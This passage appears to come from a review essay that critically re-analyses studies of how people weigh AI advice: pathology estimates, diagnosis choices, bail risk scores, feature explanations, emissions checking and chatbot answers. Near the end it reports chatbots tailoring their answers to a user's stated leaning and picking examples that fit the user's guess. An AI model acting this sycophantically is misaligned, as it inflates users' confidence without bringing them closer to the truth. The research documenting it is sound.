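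The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They first estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI. After a two-week gap meant to let them forget their answers, they repeated the task with an AI prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

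Rosbach and colleagues first examined the 216 of 560 final estimates that were wrong by more than 5 percentage points and erred in the same direction as both the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. For every additional point between the first estimate and the prediction, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the prediction. Experts' final estimates were therefore closer to the AI's prediction when their first estimates had been closer to it, which Rosbach and colleagues cite in their abstract as evidence of confirmation bias.

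The same link appears if experts treat all advice alike. Let *B* be the expert's first estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *w* the weight on advice. The final estimate is then *B* + *w*(*A* − *B*), and its distance from the advice is:

*A* − final = (1 − *w*)(*A* − *B*)

With a constant weight of 0.4, an expert who starts at 30% would respond like this:

| AI's prediction | Initial distance | Final estimate | Final distance |
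|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5 | 32% | 3 |
| 50% | 20 | 38% | 12 |
| 70% | 40 | 46% | 24 |

This expert's final distance is always 0.6 times the initial one, so it grows with the initial distance even though the expert has no preference for close advice. A constant weight of 0.39 would produce the slope of 0.61. The link between initial and final distance also appeared among final estimates within 5 points of the truth, with a slope of 0.52, so it was not limited to errors.

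Rosbach and colleagues recognise this problem and ran a second analysis to address it. They took cases in which both the first and the final estimate were wrong by more than 5 points, and divided them according to whether the AI's prediction was within 15 points of the first estimate. They then estimated how much each of the two figures contributed to the final estimate:

| | Close advice (78 cases) | Distant advice (139 cases) |
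|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 (standard error 0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

If experts gave all advice the same weight, the two columns should match. They differ, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts favoured advice close to their own wrong estimates. But the weights on the AI's prediction differ by 0.17, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives this difference a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain it. The estimated weight for close advice is especially imprecise because, when the advice is within 15 points of the expert's own estimate, it is hard to tell which of the two the final estimate followed.

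How the analysis selected cases could also have produced a difference. Suppose the true percentage is 40, the AI predicts 40, and four experts who each started at 20 give the advice weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They end at 20, 30, 36 and 40. The last two are within 5 points of the truth, so the analysis drops them. The average weight is 0.58 for all four experts but 0.25 for the two who remain. When distant advice was accurate, the analysis therefore removed the experts who had followed it most closely.

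With close advice, an expert could follow the AI completely and stay in the analysis. Rosbach and colleagues included a close case only if the AI was also wrong by more than 5 points in the same direction as the expert, so any final estimate between the two figures was wrong by more than 5 points too. A close case dropped out only if the expert moved past both figures, to a point near the truth or beyond it. Losing those cases could raise or lower the measured weight, depending on whether the expert had moved away from the advice or overshot it.

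This selection tends to lower the measured weight on distant advice. It would produce a difference in the reported direction even if experts, on average, gave close and distant advice equal weight. Analysing all 560 estimates, without selecting cases by their final answer, would avoid this problem.

Two other comparisons point the same way but are no more conclusive. On the measure of advice weight that stays between 0 and 1, the average was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. This measure moves towards 0.5 when the advice is close to the expert's first estimate and she changes her mind for other reasons. If she starts at 30%, sees advice of 32% and ends at 45% because she noticed more tumour cells the second time, she scores 0.54 without having used the advice.

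Agreement with the AI could explain why experts were more confident after advice close to their own estimates, but clear images could also make experts more confident and bring their estimates closer to the AI's. Comparing each expert's confidence on each image between the two rounds would help separate these explanations.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the average weight on advice rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a significant difference, and the slope from the first analysis fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that automation bias may overshadow confirmation bias when experts are short of time. In the constant-weight formula, the slope is 1 − *w*, so slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. A simpler possible explanation is therefore that the weaker link with agreement and the greater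 reliance on the AI are the same result measured in two ways. Relying more on the AI can also be sensible when the image is about to blur.

### Changing a diagnosis after contradiction

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used the three-step design with 81 members of the public, most of them under 35. Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to agree with the participant in four cases and contradict them in the other four. Finally, participants chose and rated their confidence again. This produced 648 trials:

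| | Advice agreed | Advice contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The experiment was designed mainly to compare an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, with a flat and plainly synthetic one. Participants found the expressive voice more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. The choice of voice had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes. The results are precise enough to make a sizeable effect on confidence unlikely, but they can't do the same for changes of diagnosis, because only four people changed their diagnosis after receiving advice that agreed with it. Participants found both voices fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have had more influence.

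The gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is not by itself evidence of confirmation bias, because almost any theory predicts a figure near zero after agreement. After contradiction, confirmation bias predicts too few changes and automation bias predicts too many. Whether 45.7% is too few, too many or about right depends on how often the advice deserved to be followed, which the experiment cannot show because the researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain how often people changed their diagnosis. The longer decision times after contradiction are also unsurprising, since people then have two answers to compare.

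Participants changed their judgement in nearly half of the cases where the advice contradicted it, which is evidence against a strong tendency to dismiss contrary advice. They were lay people judging unfamiliar symptoms, but specialists also change their minds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists read images before seeing advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The radiologists revised their reading towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

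Rosenbacke analysed data from 109 clinicians who had made 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma, a skin cancer. With AI advice, clinicians corrected some wrong diagnoses but also abandoned correct ones, and the new errors cancelled most of the improvement. The problem was greater among the most experienced clinicians.

People in Kovach and colleagues' study of faces moved furthest when advice contradicted a near-certain opinion, which can also be sensible. If someone is 90% sure, her confidence should rise to only 97% when a system that is right 80% of the time agrees with her, but fall to 69% when it disagrees. Researchers who compare the raw sizes of these changes could therefore miss a confirmation bias, because a person whose confidence changed equally in both cases would be underreacting to contradiction.

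### Confidence gained from agreement

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, which rose by almost a point after agreement but barely fell after contradiction. They argue that if someone were equally sensitive to both, confidence would fall about as much after contradiction as it rose after agreement.

This doesn't hold when people can change their answer. Suppose a woman thinks her symptoms have a 50% chance of coming from a food intolerance and a 25% chance of coming from each of two other causes. She believes that the system names the right cause 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 82%. If it names one of the other causes, the probability of a food intolerance falls to 26% and that of the system's answer rises to 61%, so she should switch. Her confidence in whichever answer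 she chooses rises from the original 50% by 32 points after agreement and 11 after contradiction, even though she has weighed both kinds of advice correctly.

The participants who switched diagnoses behaved much like this. They were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, still much less than people gained when the advice agreed with them. This looks more like confirmation bias, since they were rating the same diagnosis both times.

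But these trials come from a selected group. If half of the participants trust the system and half ignore it, agreement makes the first half more confident and doesn't affect the second, so average confidence rises. After contradiction, the first half switch diagnoses. Only those who ignore the system keep theirs, and their confidence doesn't fall. This difference between agreement and contradiction would appear even though nobody discounted the advice because it was unwelcome.

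Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate participants by how much they trusted the AI. About 21% of participants never switched after a contradiction. Comparing the gains and losses of this group alone would be a fairer test.

Research on human advice, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence that agreement inflates confidence. Yaniv and colleagues (2009) found that people became more confident when several opinions agreed, even when the opinions were redundant and so added little information. This is correlation neglect, which also seems to affect radiologists who use AI advice.

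Kappes and colleagues (2020) let participants adjust a wager on their own judgement after seeing a partner's judgement. Agreement raised the wagers more than disagreement lowered them. Participants also considered how strongly the partner held an opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed. This second result is harder to justify, because a confident objection usually deserves more attention than a hesitant one.

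People do seem to take the strength of an AI's objections into account. In the logic puzzles used by Fregosi and colleagues, confidence labels strongly affected whether participants corrected a wrong answer. The labels were prominent and the puzzles abstract, so a clinician with a diagnosis to defend might react differently.

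## Operators' beliefs about the people they judge and about machines

Operators hold some beliefs before they see a case. A judge may expect defendants of a certain age or race to reoffend, and someone checking a computer's output may expect computers to be right. Either belief can affect which advice the operator follows, even if she has not yet formed a judgement that the advice could confirm.

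### Advice that fits a stereotype

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed that stereotypes influence which advice officials follow, which they called selective adherence. This hypothesis challenges a common argument for using algorithms in government, that neutral calculations will correct officials' prejudices. Suppose a system wrongly labels 10% of both the majority and a minority as fraudsters. If an official catches half of these errors for the majority but only a fifth for the minority, she wrongly accuses 5% of the majority and 8% of the minority.

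Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers. Participants saw an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern did not appear in the third, which repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

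The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the second and third samples differed in profession as well as timing, and the effect in the second experiment may have been partly due to chance. Repeating the experiment with members of the public after the scandal would have helped separate these explanations.

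The positive result could also mean that participants were harsher towards the minority teacher whatever the prediction. If people working without advice would reject the minority teacher 40% of the time and the majority teacher 30% of the time, and a poor prediction adds 20 points to both, they will appear to follow the prediction in 60% of cases for one and 50% for the other. This would be ordinary discrimination, with no difference in how much the advice influenced them. Comparing algorithms with human experts can't rule this out, but it suggests that the effect is not specific to machines, because participants treated both sources similarly.

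### Judges who override risk scores

Court records show how professionals treat real defendants, but nobody assigned the defendants' characteristics at random. Some of the best evidence comes from Kentucky. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In 2011, the score ran from 0 to 24 and was based on 12 yes-or-no questions, which covered matters such as pending charges, missed court dates and past convictions, but not race. Pretrial officers told judges by telephone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants.

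Judges often ignored the recommendation. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied, but it rose by 4, from 63% to 67%.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined 142,089 bail decisions from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, as the comparison group. The recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had treated Black and white defendants at low and moderate risk similarly. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to avoid money bail than Black defendants with identical scores.

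Most of this gap, which looks like selective adherence, came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the recommendation, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general.

For example, suppose a judge in one county has 980 white and 20 Black defendants, and the recommendation makes her 20 points more lenient towards all of them. A judge in another county has 700 white and 300 Black defendants and becomes only 5 points more lenient. Across both counties, leniency rises by about 14 points for white defendants and 6 for Black defendants, although neither judge treated the two groups differently.

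The second judge could still be acting on a stereotype. If she thinks of her county's defendants as dangerous because many of them are Black, she might disregard the recommendation for everyone. Albright suggests a political explanation instead. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a recommendation lets them share the blame if someone they release commits a crime. Judges in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to protect them less. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants remained about as large after adjusting for judges' experience, local crime and other factors, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether the county was rural.

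Judges may also have had information that the score lacked, because they heard about the alleged incident in telephone calls that researchers could not observe. If differences in this information stayed the same over time, they would not explain why the gap appeared only after June 2011, but judges may have started to use the details as reasons for exceptions to the recommendation. Rearrests could help test this. If judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard, the riskiest Black defendants they released should have been rearrested less often than the riskiest white ones.

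In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) focuses on the overall effect of the recommendation, which made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, and does not list the racial gap among the main findings.

In Virginia, judges departed from a risk score for a reason that had little to do with prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the state's use of risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The scores affected sentences, but judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants whom the guidelines recommended for alternatives to jail or prison. They were especially lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores:

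| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. A judge who ignores a 19-year-old defendant's high score may therefore accept that he is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence, so the decision need not be a prediction error. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It also estimates that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

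In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores. This difference in leniency is closer to selective adherence than the Kentucky gap is, but it comes from a subset of courts, and the judges may again have known things that the score left out.

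### How prior beliefs and biased advice combine

In the crisis-call experiment, biased recommendations changed the decisions of people who had shown no bias without them. In a real police force or court, both the advice and the people receiving it may be biased. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) explores this situation with an agent-based model, a simulation that adds up the results of many individuals following simple rules. Four decision-makers, like police officers on patrol, wander among 1,000 people and decide whether to detain each person they meet.

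An officer starts with a prior belief, *z*, the probability she assigns to the person being guilty. Advice changes this belief to *z* raised to the power β, and she detains the person if the result is at least 0.5. Neutral advice has a β of 1 and leaves her belief unchanged. A β below 1 raises her belief, which makes her more likely to detain the person, and a β above 1 lowers it.

Suppose that, on the same evidence, a stereotype leads an officer to start with a belief of 0.45 about a minority resident and 0.35 about a majority resident. Without advice, she detains neither. If she receives advice with a β of 0.7 about both, her beliefs rise to 0.57 and 0.48, and she detains only the minority resident. She responded to the advice by the same rule both times, but she appears to have followed it selectively because the stereotype had already brought the minority resident closer to the threshold.

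The effects across many encounters depend on how the officers' prior beliefs are distributed. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied compared "hesitant" officers, whose prior beliefs averaged 0.25, with "aggressive" ones, whose beliefs averaged 0.75. If we assume for illustration that the beliefs in each group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the rule gives these shares of encounters ending in detention:

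| Officers | Advice favours detention (β = 0.5) | Neutral advice (β = 1) | Advice favours release (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50% | 5% | under 1% |
| Aggressive | almost 100% | 95% | 61% |

The effects of the advice and of officers' prior beliefs partly cancel when they push in opposite directions and add up when they push in the same direction. Advice that favours detention changes little among aggressive officers, however, because they already detain almost everyone. In the full simulations, similarly, officers with biased beliefs changed their behaviour mainly after fairly extreme advice in the opposite direction. An auditor who looked only at the overall detention rate could be misled, because hesitant officers with advice that favours detention detain people in half of all encounters, the same share as unbiased officers with neutral advice.

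The simulations also included a polarised force, half hesitant and half aggressive, which responded to advice favouring detention but not to advice favouring release. The range of advice may partly explain this. An officer detains everyone when β is 0, the strongest setting for detention, but when β is 2, the strongest setting for release, she still detains anyone for whom her prior belief is above 0.71. The aggressive officers' average prior is higher than that.

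Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied modeled human advice by adding a random number to each updated belief, because human advisers are less consistent than algorithms. This noise reduced the effect of biased advice. For example, when prior beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, advice with a β of 0.25 led to detention in 94% of encounters without noise and 80% with the most noise they simulated. They conclude that noise makes people return to their prior beliefs, much as confirmation bias would.

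Under the model's own rule, however, noise weakens the influence of both the advice and the prior belief, and makes decisions more random. With neutral advice, the hesitant officers in the table detain people in 5% of encounters, but this rises to about 25% with the most noise, which is a move away from their prior beliefs. The model cannot show whether this improves accuracy, because it assigns prior beliefs regardless of whether the person is guilty. A real officer who knew something about the person would lose some of the benefit of that knowledge.

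### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

Beliefs about machines can affect decisions even when there are no people to stereotype. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and included errors such as a wrong digit or a value from the wrong year. They measured performance on the last seven screens, where four of the figures were wrong.

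A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the more sceptical participants, such as a habit of checking carefully, might explain part of the difference.

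Scepticism also improved accuracy because most of the figures were wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a sceptic catches 75% of wrong figures and rejects 35% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 30%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 67%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptic would be right 66% of the time and the enthusiast about 70%. Which attitude is more accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong.

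People can also accept an AI's wrong suggestions without trusting it, simply because correcting them takes work. In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a value corrected significantly fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The researchers interpret this as people avoiding effort.

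But the extra step did not make participants less accurate overall. They were right 68% of the time with it and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in a fuller analysis. With the extra step, they missed more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Some may have avoided the work, while others may have gone back to the table to find the right value and discovered that the AI was correct. The extra step would still be a poor design for a company mainly concerned with undetected errors.

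A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, and it also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. The second result may not mean that early experience with a system has no effect on later reliance, because participants apparently received no feedback, so the first errors could lower their opinion of the AI only if they noticed them. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

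### Expectations carried from one task to another

General-purpose chatbots make it harder to form accurate expectations, because one system can be good at grammar and poor at planning a trip. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people make a total of 7,200 decisions with a simulated AI while checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

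Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore expect it to be about 6 to 8 points more accurate at planning travel than someone who finished thinking it was right 70% of the time.

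Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, but some carry-over can be reasonable. A system that handles grammar well may come from a better developer and so be more likely to handle travel well too. The carry-over is too large only if performance on one task predicts performance on the next less strongly than participants assumed. Part of the association may reflect stable differences between people, since an optimist would tend to give high estimates in every task. Participants who were generally more trusting of automation did start with higher expectations.

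Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires. The size of this error depends on how firmly they held their initial beliefs. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, a belief as firm as if she had seen ten answers, and then sees it get four out of ten right. Combining the two gives 11 right answers out of 20, so her estimate should fall from 70% to 55%. If she stops at 62.5%, she has updated at half the proper rate. But if her initial belief was as firm as if she had seen 30 answers, 62.5% is the correct estimate.

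These beliefs were the main influence on whether participants accepted the AI's output. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, more confident people relied less on the AI than less confident people who held the same beliefs about its accuracy, but according to its introduction, confidence did not predict reliance once those beliefs were taken into account.

### Justified expectations and biased readings

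Suppose someone checking emissions figures knows that the AI is right 90% of the time and that she misreads a table 5% of the time. If she thinks a figure is wrong, the chance that she is right is only about 68%, so she has good reason to look again before correcting it. If the AI were right only half the time, the chance would be 95%. A favourable view of the AI can therefore justify fewer immediate corrections, as long as that view is based on the system's record on similar tables.

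The same expectation leads to bias when it changes how she reads the table. If she skips the column headings because the AI is probably right, she may fail to see that the figure belongs to another year. She may then treat her own reading as independent confirmation of the AI's answer, and so count her trust in the AI twice. Researchers can't distinguish this bias from a justified reluctance to overrule a good system using correction rates, but they could by having some participants write down the figure before they see the AI's answer. If people with favourable attitudes read the table as accurately as others when alone, but less accurately when the AI's answer is on the screen, their belief has affected how they read it.

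Beliefs about groups can involve the same double counting. A judge may know that rearrest is more common in one group than another, but a risk score based on past convictions and pending charges may already reflect much of that difference. If she raises her estimate again because of the defendant's group, she uses the same information twice. Group membership would improve the prediction only if rearrest rates still differed between the groups among defendants with the same score. Even then, the court would have to decide separately whether it is fair to hold group membership against an individual.

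## Explanations and chatbot answers that fit the user's view

A risk score is a single number, so a judge has little opportunity to read it selectively. If the system also gives reasons, she can accept the ones that fit her view and ignore the rest. With a chatbot, she can also influence which reasons she gets by how she words her question. In both cases, she may end up too certain even if every statement she reads is true.

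### Choosing among the reasons in an explanation

Many systems explain a prediction by listing how much each piece of information, or feature, contributed to it. For the patient with a 30% probability of pneumonia, the screen might show that fever added 12 percentage points and normal breathing subtracted 5. LIME, a common method, makes slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the listed contributions.

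*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer et al., 2023) tested what people learn from such lists. In the first experiment, 607 members of the public decided whether to invest with borrowers who could repay them or keep the money. Repayment doubled the investor's stake. Participants saw ten traits for each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and then repeated the first ten without the AI. About half also saw LIME's results as coloured bars during the 20 assisted decisions. Participants never found out which borrowers had repaid.

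At first, participants relied most on agreeableness, which the AI treated as almost irrelevant. They already saw competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one, and the AI relied heavily on both. The explanations changed the weight that participants gave to these traits as follows:

| Trait | While explanations were visible | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | +240% | +149% |
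| Patience | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | −45% | No significant change |

Once the bars disappeared, participants kept relying more on the two traits that the explanations had supported, but went back to relying on agreeableness as well. Bauer et al. suggest that this asymmetry reflects confirmation bias. It could also have a simpler cause, since a long bar is easier to notice and remember than a short one. The bars showed how much the AI relied on each trait, so competitiveness had a long bar and agreeableness had a short one.

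Trust in the AI did not remove the asymmetry. In an earlier working paper on the same experiment, also titled *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), participants who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time learned more from the explanations than the others, but even they went back to relying on agreeableness afterwards.

The explanations also made decisions worse. Participants chose correctly 57.5% of the time with explanations and 63.1% with the prediction alone, and the gap remained when they later decided without the AI (56.5% against 62.7%). While participants had the AI's help, the loss came from decisions about very competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. Participants with explanations overruled this prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without.

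Participants may have counted competitiveness twice. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of repayment after subtracting 13 points for competitiveness. If a participant sees the long red bar for competitiveness, which matches her suspicion, and subtracts another 13 points, she arrives at 47% and keeps her money.

Chance may have made this mistake look more harmful than it usually is. The AI must have been right about all of these very competitive borrowers, because the share of overruled predictions and the share of correct decisions among them add up to 100%. It was right about only 70% of the whole pool, which had just 50 borrowers according to Bauer and colleagues.

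### Property experts and conflicting explanations

In their second experiment, Bauer et al. asked 153 experts from the German property industry how much three features raised or lowered an apartment's price per square metre: its city, a balcony, and the local share of Green voters. The experts then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations, and stated their beliefs about the features again. The explanations used SHAP, another method of dividing a prediction among features, and gave each feature's contribution in euros.

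Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros, while those in the other two groups changed theirs by about 165. Bauer et al. counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. They then estimated how much each euro in the explanation contributed to the expert's final belief:

| Confidence in the initial belief | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
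|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Suppose an explanation attributes 600 euros to a balcony. The explanation would contribute about 268 euros to a confident expert's final estimate if she already thought that balconies raise prices, but only 87 euros if she thought they lower them. Confident experts gave confirming explanations about as much weight as less confident experts did, but gave conflicting explanations less than half as much weight as the less confident experts did.

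This is better evidence of confirmation bias than the first experiment because Bauer et al. measured each expert's beliefs directly. The role of confidence is less certain. The gap between confirming and conflicting explanations was larger for confident beliefs, and statistically significant only for them, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference in size.

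Bauer et al. argue that a person who follows Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fit her view. This holds if she considers all the explanations equally reliable. If she is unsure how good the system is, a claim that contradicts something she knows well is a reason to doubt the system. She can then reasonably give that claim less weight, which could also explain the gap.

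Alternatively, the experts whose views the explanations confirmed may have known the market better. Their second answers might then have been close to the AI's figures even if they had never seen those figures. The published comparison of confirming and conflicting explanations can't rule this out because it covers only experts who saw explanations. Repeating the comparison with the experts who worked without help would show how much of the gap arises without the AI's help.

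The explanations also affected how the experts judged a different market. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about 652 euros to the price and a low share took away about 613. All experts then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without any help. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated 3,140 euros on average, compared with 4,752 for those who had worked without AI. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were 6,092 and 5,231. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but a belief strengthened by an explanation can evidently influence decisions for which the system gave no advice.

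### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

An explanation can also persuade an operator to give up a correct judgement. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants abandoned 1.0 correct answers and corrected 0.6 wrong ones.

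Participants who saw explanations rated the system as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent were more likely both to correct a wrong answer and to abandon a right one, and the two associations were almost equally strong (0.174 and 0.173 in standardised units).

Matschak and colleagues then split each association into direct and indirect paths. When the advice was wrong, transparency was directly linked to fewer abandoned answers (−0.255). A larger indirect link in the opposite direction (0.428) outweighed this, because people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. When the advice was right, no individual path was significant. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations make people rely more on advice without helping them recognise when they should.

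The evidence for this is weaker than the path analysis suggests. Participants rated transparency, competence and responsibility after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and seeing them correlated at just 0.105 with abandoning correct answers, which is not statistically significant for 200 people.

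These errors are closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias, because the participants gave up their own views. The property experts kept their views when an explanation contradicted them. They were professionals judging a familiar market, while the car study used members of the public who found the task difficult. The same kind of explanation may therefore have different effects depending on how strongly the reader already holds a view.

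### From a belief to a narrower question

In these experiments, the researchers chose which explanation participants saw, but in a conversation, the answers depend partly on the user's questions. Suppose the physician who suspects bronchitis asks a chatbot which of her patient's symptoms fit bronchitis. An accurate answer could list the cough and the fever without mentioning pneumonia. She becomes more confident and asks how to treat bronchitis, which makes the chatbot even less likely to mention another diagnosis. She has read nothing false, but she has seen only the evidence for bronchitis.

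Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and that the results tend to maintain those beliefs. They observed this with both Google and ChatGPT, but in separate studies, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot or a search engine gives users more one-sided information. In two further studies, they built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader answers than users had asked for, and people changed their beliefs more.

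Chatbots also adapt their answers when a user reveals a leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 30 decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger, using pairs of opening messages that differed only in the user's stated leaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o were 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured that leaning. The researchers sent the same messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average.

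The next step, from a slanted answer to greater confidence, does not require any bias in the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with Bayes' rule. The probability that a person should give to a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* is proportional to:

P(*d*|*h*) × P(*h*)

This calculation assumes that the example came from the real world, regardless of what she believes. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the hypothesis she has just stated, that assumption is false and her calculation gives the wrong result.

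Suppose she is trying to discover a rule for number triplets. She considers two rules equally likely, a narrow one that allows 10 triplets and a broad one that allows those 10 and 90 others. She happens to name the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her one of the 10. She takes this triplet to have had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so she raises the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to 91%. A second example raises it to 99%. If the broad rule is the true one and the chatbot had chosen at random from all 100 triplets, the first example would have had a 90% chance of refuting her guess.

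Now suppose many people do this and half of them name the broad rule. For that half, the chatbot picks examples from all 100 triplets, and their average belief in the narrow rule falls to 9%. The average across both halves is still 50%, so everyone has become more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

### A number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction by giving 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which a chatbot supplied the examples. After each guess, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, showed another triplet, until participants had made three guesses and rated their confidence in each. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

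| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

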